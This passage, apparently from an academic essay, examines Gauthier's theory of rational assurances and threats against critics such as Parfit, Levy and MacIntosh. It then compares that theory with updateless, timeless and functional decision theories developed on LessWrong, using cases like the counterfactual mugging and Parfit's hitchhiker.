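An assurance can also turn out badly. Gauthier adds chance to the farmers' story, so that an exchange of help will probably benefit the narrator but may ruin him. The narrator learns whether he has been lucky after the neighbour has helped and before he has to help in return. The numbers measure how well each man's life goes.

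| | Narrator | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Neither helps | 5 | 9 |
| Both help, good luck (probability 0.8) | 8 | 10 |
| Both help, bad luck (probability 0.2) | 0 | 10 |
| Only the neighbour helps | 10 | 0 |

If the narrator gives an unconditional assurance and keeps it, he can expect 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, compared with 5 if neither man helps, so giving the assurance looks rational. But if his luck is bad, keeping it yields 0, and he would have had 5 without it. By Gauthier's test he should break it in that case. He knows this in advance, so the only assurance he can sincerely give is that he will help if his luck is good.

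That is not enough for the neighbour, who would expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 from helping and gets 9 by staying at home. He therefore doesn't help, and the men end up with 5 and 9 when they could have expected 6.4 and 10 from an unconditional exchange. With these payoffs, such an exchange is worthwhile for the narrator whenever the chance of good luck is above 62.5 per cent, but the neighbour will accept the conditional assurance only if that chance is above 90 per cent. Between those figures, Gauthier's test prevents an exchange that would benefit both men.

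The bad luck can also come from the partner. MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, describes a partner who is 80 per cent likely to cooperate first if you make it certain that you will cooperate second. The partner may still defect, and you would then have to cooperate anyway, so Gauthier's test rules out this commitment too.

Gauthier once held a view that avoids these losses. On that view, a person keeps a commitment if she still thinks it was rational given what she knew when she made it, and if she is in a situation she had allowed for. A narrator who reasoned this way would help even after bad luck, and so could give the assurance the neighbour wants.

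Gauthier had applied this view to nuclear deterrence, arguing in the mid-1980s that if threatening retaliation is rational, retaliating when the threat fails is rational too (Kroon 1996, *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*). David Lewis accepted that forming the intention could be rational but denied that retaliating would be. Gauthier replied that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. Parfit objected that a policy of deterrence requires only the intention, and that the act is an unwelcome side effect.

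By 1994 Gauthier thought that his earlier view made people disregard what they had learned. Someone who makes a threat believes that making it is her best option. When it fails, she knows that she would have done better not to make it, and she ignores this if she carries out the threat. In an ordinary exchange of help, by contrast, once the neighbour has helped, the narrator has got what he gave the assurance for, so he has learned nothing that counts against having given it.

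This explains why Gauthier treats failed threats and ordinary assurances differently, but it is less convincing for the chancy harvest. The narrator knew he would have bad luck one time in five and included that loss in his estimate of 6.4, so the estimate was not wrong. Gauthier first treated the loss as part of a gamble worth taking, but later treated it as a reason to stop.

### Policies and apocalyptic threats

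Gauthier recovers part of his earlier position by considering policies, meaning standing intentions that cover a kind of situation. A firm might have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. Retaliating in a particular case may cost the firm more than it brings in, even counting the effect on its reputation. But the firm's managers should compare retaliating with having had no such policy. If the policy has deterred enough price cuts that the firm is still better off than it would have been without it, retaliating is rational.

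A policy can also make it rational to honor a risky assurance. Suppose the narrator stays on his farm and makes the same unconditional exchange every year. In five years with average luck, he gains 3 in each of four years and loses 5 in the other, so he ends up 7 ahead. He can rationally help in the bad year because the policy as a whole has benefited him. But a farmer about to retire to Florida has only one harvest left, so he has no other harvests to make up for a loss.

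Gauthier excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would bring utter disaster on the person who carried them out. Making such a threat might offer her the best prospects at the start, because the chance of failure is tiny. But if the threat failed, the disaster from carrying it out would outweigh everything she had gained or could hope to gain from her policy, so she would have no reason to carry it out. Because she foresees this, she cannot sincerely make the threat, even if making it would have saved her from serious misfortune.

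Gauthier accepts that this limits his theory. People who reason well by it can still miss benefits they might have had, which was his complaint about the orthodox view. He concludes that no account of reasons can guarantee that a person's acts will look best from every point in her life. He thinks going back to the earlier theory would not help, because it would require a person to carry out an apocalyptic threat while knowing that it was ruining her.

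### What the critics say about the revised theory

Gauthier made a similar concession in a separate reply to Parfit, that a disposition binds only if the agent still has reason to believe that acquiring it made her life go better. Parfit responds by changing the island story. Suppose that ignoring threats once saved the man's life, and that a rescue party has just landed when the owner demands the coconut. The man has gained more from his disposition than he now stands to lose, so it seems he should refuse and die. The test for policies seems to give the same result, since he would have done worse without the policy.

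Gauthier could reply that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is still beneficial. The man could then rationally hand over the coconut, but a trustworthy person could also rationally drop her trustworthiness just long enough to break a promise in secret. Parfit grants that appealing to commitment is somewhat plausible when someone has benefited from being trustworthy, but finds it much less plausible for behaviour involving threats. This suggests that Gauthier's test is most secure for single assurances, and that its difficulty with the coconut case comes from extending it to policies about threats.

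Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, agrees that intending to drink the toxin is rational, and that intending and drinking is a better course than doing neither, but he denies that this makes drinking rational. Gauthier judges the course by comparing its outcome with that of the alternative. By the same reasoning, he should compare drinking with not drinking, and not drinking has the better outcome. Levy says that people may do better overall if they stick to good courses of action, but that a good course can still contain an irrational step.

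A defender of Gauthier can reject the comparison between courses and single acts, since the dispute is about whether to judge acts singly. She can add that a person who agrees with Levy about drinking may be unable, for the reason Kavka gave, to start the course that Levy calls rational. Levy accepts this possibility. It counts against Levy's view only if a theory of rationality should let people get such benefits, and Parfit and Levy both deny that it must.

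*Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) discusses Mark Vorobej's objection to Gauthier's earlier theory. Before an attack, it is best to be disposed to retaliate, but after one it is best not to be. If rational acts are those that express the best disposition, the rational act after an attack is to hold back, and anyone who knows this cannot sincerely threaten to retaliate. MacIntosh argues that the 1994 theory has the same problem with assurances. Once the neighbour has helped, the narrator would benefit from replacing his intention to help in return with an intention to stay at home.

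Gauthier answered in a letter to MacIntosh that a person whose commitments lapsed in this way would not have been deliberating in the most advantageous way, since others would know that her commitments were empty. MacIntosh agrees, but doubts that Gauthier has described a way of deliberating that avoids the problem, because the agent still judges her intentions by the same desires. A defender can reply that under the 1994 test, the narrator asks whether keeping his assurance leaves him better off than if he had given none, rather than which intention would now be best to have. Keeping the assurance still passes that test after the neighbour has helped.

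MacIntosh's objection about threats is harder to answer. Suppose someone could prevent an attack by arranging for a brainwasher to give her a desire to retaliate. The arrangement would improve her prospects, so Gauthier's theory recommends it. But it would also give her an intention that the theory forbids, so MacIntosh calls the theory incoherent. A defender could borrow Parfit's reply that arranging to have an intention and acting on it are different acts, so one can be rational even if the other is not. But Gauthier would then be advising a rational person to corrupt her own reasoning, as Kavka advised his deterrer to do, and he had offered his theory as a way to avoid that.

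In MacIntosh's own theory, a rational person's desires change whenever changing them would best serve the desires she already has. So a deterrer who wants to minimize harm comes to make an exception for the harm she would have to inflict if her threat failed. If it does fail, she wants to retaliate, and going back to her old desires would frustrate the ones she has now. MacIntosh thinks a fully rational person would change in this way without a drug or a hypnotist. Such a person could make even apocalyptic threats. But if she had to carry one out, the change in her desires would not make the disaster any smaller, and she would count it as a success only because of that change.

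## Updateless decision theory and the earlier literature on LessWrong

By 1994 Gauthier thought that a rational agent drops a commitment once keeping it would leave her worse off than never having made it, even if making it was a good bet. In March 2009 Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to LessWrong, described a bet that the agent hears about only after losing it. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent should pay anyway.

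### The counterfactual mugging and the hitchhiker

In the problem Nesov called the counterfactual mugging, an honest being that predicts people's choices, usually named Omega on the forum, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100, though paying will bring you nothing. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails.

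Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and being someone who refuses has an expected value of zero. After the toss, you know that the coin landed tails, and paying costs you $100. Causal decision theorists therefore refuse. Treating the act as evidence gives you no reason to pay either, since you already know how the coin landed.

LessWrong writers often discuss a related case, Parfit's hitchhiker, which they named after an example in *Reasons and Persons*. A traveller stranded in a desert will die unless a driver takes him to town. The driver is good at reading people and will take the traveller only if the traveller is going to pay on arrival. Once in town, the traveller no longer needs the driver, so a straightforward maximizer would not pay. The driver can see this and leaves such a traveller in the desert.

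In both cases, people who would pay do better on average. But the hitchhiker has already been rescued when he pays, while the person who pays Omega has received nothing and won't receive anything later.

### Wei Dai's proposal

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, set out the first version of UDT in August 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The post describes the agent as a program, S, that receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output Y.

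Wei Dai asks what follows if S returns Y on input X. Any program that runs S on X will then get Y. So will a program that runs some other routine, provided that routine always gives the same output as S. An accurate predictor's model of the agent is a routine of this kind. Wei Dai also treats the physical universe as a program with S running somewhere inside it. Since S may not know which universe it is in, it has a list of world-programs P₁, P₂ and so on, and a utility function U over their histories E₁, E₂ and so on. It returns the output Y that maximizes

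Σ P_Y(⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩) × U(⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩)

where the sum runs over the possible combinations of histories, and P_Y is the probability S gives each combination if it returns Y on input X. How S should arrive at these probabilities is an open problem, because they concern the output of a computation that S has not finished. Wei Dai simply assumes a "mathematical intuition" that supplies them.

S does not discard the other worlds when its input shows which one it is in. Wei Dai's version of the mugging starts the agent with $100 and has Omega ask for the money on heads. If S returns "give $100" on the input "heads", it ends with nothing in the heads world and $10,100 in the tails world, for an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it ends with $100 in both worlds. S counts the tails world even after receiving "heads", because in that world Omega predicts what S would return on "heads".

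Paying can be worthwhile even if Omega is an imperfect predictor. It costs S an average of $50, and each percentage point it adds to the chance that Omega predicts payment is worth $50 (½ × 0.01 × $10,000). So paying is worthwhile if it raises that chance by more than one point.

Wei Dai uses an urn of five red and five white balls to show that an agent that never updates can still act as if it learns. As someone draws the balls one by one, S has to state the probability that the next is red, with more accurate forecasts scoring higher. S chooses the outputs with the best average score over all possible orders of the balls. The best output is always the share of red balls among those left, so S answers 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball. A Bayesian who updated would give the same answers. The two methods differ only when an agent's output on one input affects what happens in worlds where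 it receives another.

### Choosing a whole policy

The 2009 rule selects an output only for the input that S has received, so it can fail when two copies of S receive different inputs and have to coordinate. Suppose one copy receives "1", the other receives "2", and each earns $10 if one returns A and the other returns B. The first copy cannot tell whether A is a good output without knowing what S returns on "2", and the second has the same problem. Both may return A and earn nothing.

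In February 2010 Wei Dai fixed this in a follow-up post, *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy*. The agent now compares whole policies, such as "A on 1, B on 2", and does what the best one prescribes for the input it has received. Identical copies will choose the same policy if they break ties the same way. Sugden's footballers solve a similar problem by asking what they should do together.

A comment beneath the 2009 post had already come close to this idea. Its writer imagined that the creator of S had unlimited time to write a table of the best output for every possible input, and proposed that S should return the output the table would list. Another commenter called this "pass the buck" decision theory. The first commenter also asked what would happen if two people each had to design a program to play a single prisoner's dilemma, and neither program could read the other's code. If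 the designers would rationally defect, they should design programs that defect. Gauthier similarly accepted that people do not benefit from constraint when they cannot read one another's dispositions.

### What LessWrong writers took from the philosophers

Wei Dai presented the 2009 proposal as a synthesis of ideas from the forum with a few additions. The post does not mention Gauthier, McClennen or Kavka, though Wei Dai may have read them. The forum's wiki article, *Updateless Decision Theory*, introduces UDT as a response to dynamic inconsistency, with the example of people who keep snoozing their alarms. McClennen's work on individual choice also began with plans that people later want to abandon.

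The clearest link to this literature is *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), in which LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, sets out the theory Wei Dai had given up waiting for. Yudkowsky proposes that an agent should choose as if it determines the output of the computation it carries out, everywhere that computation occurs. He discusses McClennen's 1985 paper at length, including its two-player game and the Allais example. He accepts that resolute agents do better than sophisticated ones, who pay to bind themselves. But he thinks it is better still "to have no need of resoluteness", because the agent's way of deciding gives the same answer whenever it is used.

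Yudkowsky sees that in the game, unlike in the Allais example, the plan has to influence another player, and a silent resolution might not do that. He therefore proposes that wanting to bind oneself early is a sign of dynamic inconsistency if agents who decide early get the same outcome as agents who make the same choice at the last moment. Newcomb's problem meets this condition because the predictor foresees late decisions as well as early ones. McClennen's game may not, because McClennen never says that the first player can predict the second so reliably.

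Yudkowsky also uses the test against evidential decision theory, on which an agent chooses the act that would be the best news. In his example, experimenters secretly give each subject one of two sodas, with equal probability. One soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and earns its drinkers a million dollars, while the other creates a desire for vanilla and earns them nothing. Eating vanilla pays an extra $1,000. Of the people who chose each flavour, 90 per cent had drunk the matching soda. When choosing a flavour, the agent therefore expects $900,000 if they eat chocolate and $101,000 if they eat vanilla, so they choose chocolate. But before drinking the soda, the same agent would commit to vanilla, because a commitment made then is no evidence about which soda they will get.

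The reference list in Yudkowsky's paper includes *Reasons and Persons* and the 1985 collection that contains McClennen's chapter, but it has no entry for either Gauthier or Kavka. Gauthier's chapter is next to McClennen's in that collection, so Yudkowsky could easily have come across Gauthier's theory, but nothing in the paper suggests that he drew on it.

In August 2010 the philosopher Richard Chappell made the connection with Gauthier explicit on LessWrong, naming him as the academic defender of the forum's view that people should act on the dispositions they would wish to have. Chappell used Parfit's case of the threat-ignorer to argue against this view. A contributor called SilasBarta defended it at about the same time in *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*. In SilasBarta's version of the hitchhiker, Omega rescues only those it predicts will pay one cent, and the traveller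 never speaks to it. Everyone who wakes up in safety will therefore pay. SilasBarta concludes that requiring every rational act to bring a future benefit is too strict.

SilasBarta extends the argument to evolution. Parents who did not care for their children left fewer descendants, so living people have inherited a tendency to make such sacrifices, which they experience as morality. A commenter replied that ordinary decision theory can explain this behaviour if people evolved a dislike of breaking promises. On that account, the hitchhiker pays because he would rather lose the money than break his word. MacIntosh had interpreted Gauthier's constrained maximizer in much the same way.

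SilasBarta's argument does not answer Parfit's case. SilasBarta set the payment at one cent to make paying seem obviously right, whereas the threat-ignorer has to give up his life. If an act can be rational without any future benefit, refusing to hand over the coconut might be rational, but someone who finds that conclusion absurd has a reason to reject the premise.

### Academic comparisons

In a paper, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defended functional decision theory, a successor to timeless and updateless decision theory, on which an agent asks what would happen if the theory itself recommended a given act. The decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper and published his report as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He complains that the theory closely resembles Gauthier's proposal in *Morals by agreement* and Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory", and that the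 paper mentions neither.

Schwarz also objects to the theory itself, much as Parfit objected to Gauthier. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to reveal a ruinous secret about you unless you pay $1. Yudkowsky and Soares would have you refuse, because blackmailers tend not to target people who refuse. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so you can no longer choose to avoid it. He would rather design an agent who follows causal decision theory but is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in.

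This example requires an extremely accurate predictor. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and people who pay are always blackmailed, then refusing to pay the dollar is the better policy only if fewer than one refuser in a million is blackmailed. With a less reliable blackmailer, an updateless agent would pay. Schwarz's objection is stronger if the demand is for $10,000, since refusing is then the better policy whenever fewer than one refuser in a hundred is blackmailed.

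In *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), Greene groups Gauthier and McClennen with other philosophers who want to connect rationality more closely with success. Greene discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent sees the contents of both boxes before choosing. Causal and evidential decision theorists both take two boxes here, so they usually find the large box empty. Greene compares the disagreement over this case to a choice between two experiments. One varies the act while holding the contents fixed, and taking both boxes then adds $1,000. The other varies the agent's decision theory, which the predictor responds to, so agents whose theory recommends taking one box usually get the $1 million.

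Greene's comparison shows that Gauthier and UDT's defenders both evaluate a way of deciding by its results. It does not refute Parfit, who accepts the result of the second experiment but thinks only the first shows which act is rational.

More recent LessWrong writing often treats the issue as one of commitment. Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, suggests that the forum's verdicts would seem less absurd if people saw them as cooperation with their past selves. Abram Demski wrote *Coherent Care* for friends who were still unconvinced by UDT, though he does not think UDT is perfect. A comment on his post gives a policy for Newcomb's problem with visible contents, which is to take one box if both are full and both if the large one is empty.

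### The theories case by case

Gauthier discussed the toxin puzzle, the chancy harvest and failed threats, and Wei Dai worked through counterfactual mugging. The entries marked with an asterisk are inferences from what each of them wrote.

| Case | Gauthier in 1994 | McClennen | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin, after payment | Drink | Drink* | Drink, if the scanner detects only intentions the agent will carry out* |
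| Chancy harvest, after bad luck | Do not help | Unclear* | Help, if the neighbour is a good enough judge* |
| Counterfactual mugging | Do not pay* | Unclear* | Pay |
| Failed threat | Do not carry it out | Unclear* | Carry it out, if the policy was worth its risks* |

All three theories can recommend drinking Kavka's toxin after the money has arrived. Gauthier's agent drinks because the commitment passes his 1994 test, and McClennen's because drinking was part of the plan. An updateless agent compares policies by their results. If it could intend at midnight to drink the toxin and then pour it away the next day, that policy would be better than drinking. It drinks only because, as Kavka argued, a person who foresees pouring the toxin away cannot form the intention to drink it.

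Gauthier's and McClennen's agents have also formed an intention or adopted a plan, whereas an updateless agent may never have considered the situation before. It works out which policy would have looked best beforehand and follows that, so it would pay SilasBarta's Omega without having promised anything. Schmied's idea of cooperating with a past self fits the toxin puzzle well, because the past self wanted the agent to drink. In the mugging, the past self had never heard of Omega's offer, so the agent has to do what that self would have wanted.

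Schwarz says that someone who binds themselves to take one box turns their later self into an automaton, which carries out the plan without making a decision. An updateless agent still decides when the time comes, but it evaluates policies instead of single acts, so this description doesn't fit it.

In the chancy harvest case, an updateless narrator would help even after bad luck, because before he knows his luck, an unconditional exchange is worth 6.4 to him and harvesting alone is worth only 5. Gauthier's earlier theory also required him to help.

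The updateless verdict depends on how well the neighbour can judge the narrator. Suppose the neighbour helps only if he thinks the narrator will return the help whatever happens, and he is right with probability *a*. Always returning help is then worth 6.4*a* + 5(1 − *a*), while never returning it is worth 5*a* + 10(1 − *a*). Always returning help is worth more when *a* is above about 78 per cent. At that level it is also better than helping only after good luck. The neighbour's judgement plays the same role as translucency in Gauthier's theory.

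But UDT also covers cases in which nobody detects anything. If two identical programs with identical inputs play a prisoner's dilemma, each can reason that the other will return the same output, and both cooperate. A constrained maximizer cooperates only if she has some reason to expect her partner to cooperate. Schwarz thinks that relying on such correlations leads to strange results. He imagines someone whose life would be miserable if he had children, and whose father probably faced the same choice and used functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so he should have them according to the theory. Gauthier's theory avoids this result, since a person's own disposition has no effect on what his father did.

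In the counterfactual mugging, a person who has lost the toss should keep the money under Gauthier's 1994 test, which compares paying $100 with never having been committed to pay. If Omega made the offer repeatedly, paying could be rational under Gauthier's test for policies, because someone with a policy of paying would be $9,900 ahead after one win and one loss. UDT requires payment even when the only toss is lost, because it evaluates the policy by the prior alone.

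McClennen's position is harder to determine. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a book chapter about his theory, a plan has to be defensible both when the agent makes it and when the agent acts on it. Planning saves resources that the agent values at both times. Someone who has lost the toss gains nothing by paying, so a plan to pay seems to fail this requirement. The chancy harvest after bad luck and the failed threat seem to fail for the same reason. Yet McClennen also thinks that a resolute agent's preferences among acts can depend on the plan, and an agent who preferred paying because it was part of the plan could defend the plan at both times.

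Suppose a threat succeeds 95 per cent of the time and gains the agent 10 when it does, while carrying it out after a failure loses the agent 50. The policy has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7, so an updateless agent with no better policy would carry out the threat if it failed. By the same standard, Parfit's threat-ignorer should refuse to hand over the coconut, provided that the risk of the owner forgetting was small enough to be worth taking. Gauthier would have accepted the reasoning about failed threats in the mid-1980s, but by 1994 he had revised his theory to avoid both consequences.

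### Expected utility

UDT in its usual form keeps expected utility, so it excludes the Allais preferences that McClennen's resolute chooser can keep. An updateless agent therefore doesn't have to resist the change of mind that those preferences can cause. It pays Omega for a different reason: its output when the coin lands one way affects what it receives when the coin lands the other way.

Wei Dai's original proposal leaves more room for McClennen's view than this suggests. Its utility function ranks combinations of histories across all the worlds the agent cares about. Probabilities for the separate worlds appear only when the agent's preferences about one world do not depend on what happens in another. An agent with the Allais preferences might therefore fit the general version, if what it wants in the world where it reaches the choice depends on what happens in the worlds where it doesn't.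 Wei Dai does use expected utility to handle uncertainty about mathematics, but calls this a placeholder until someone solves that problem.
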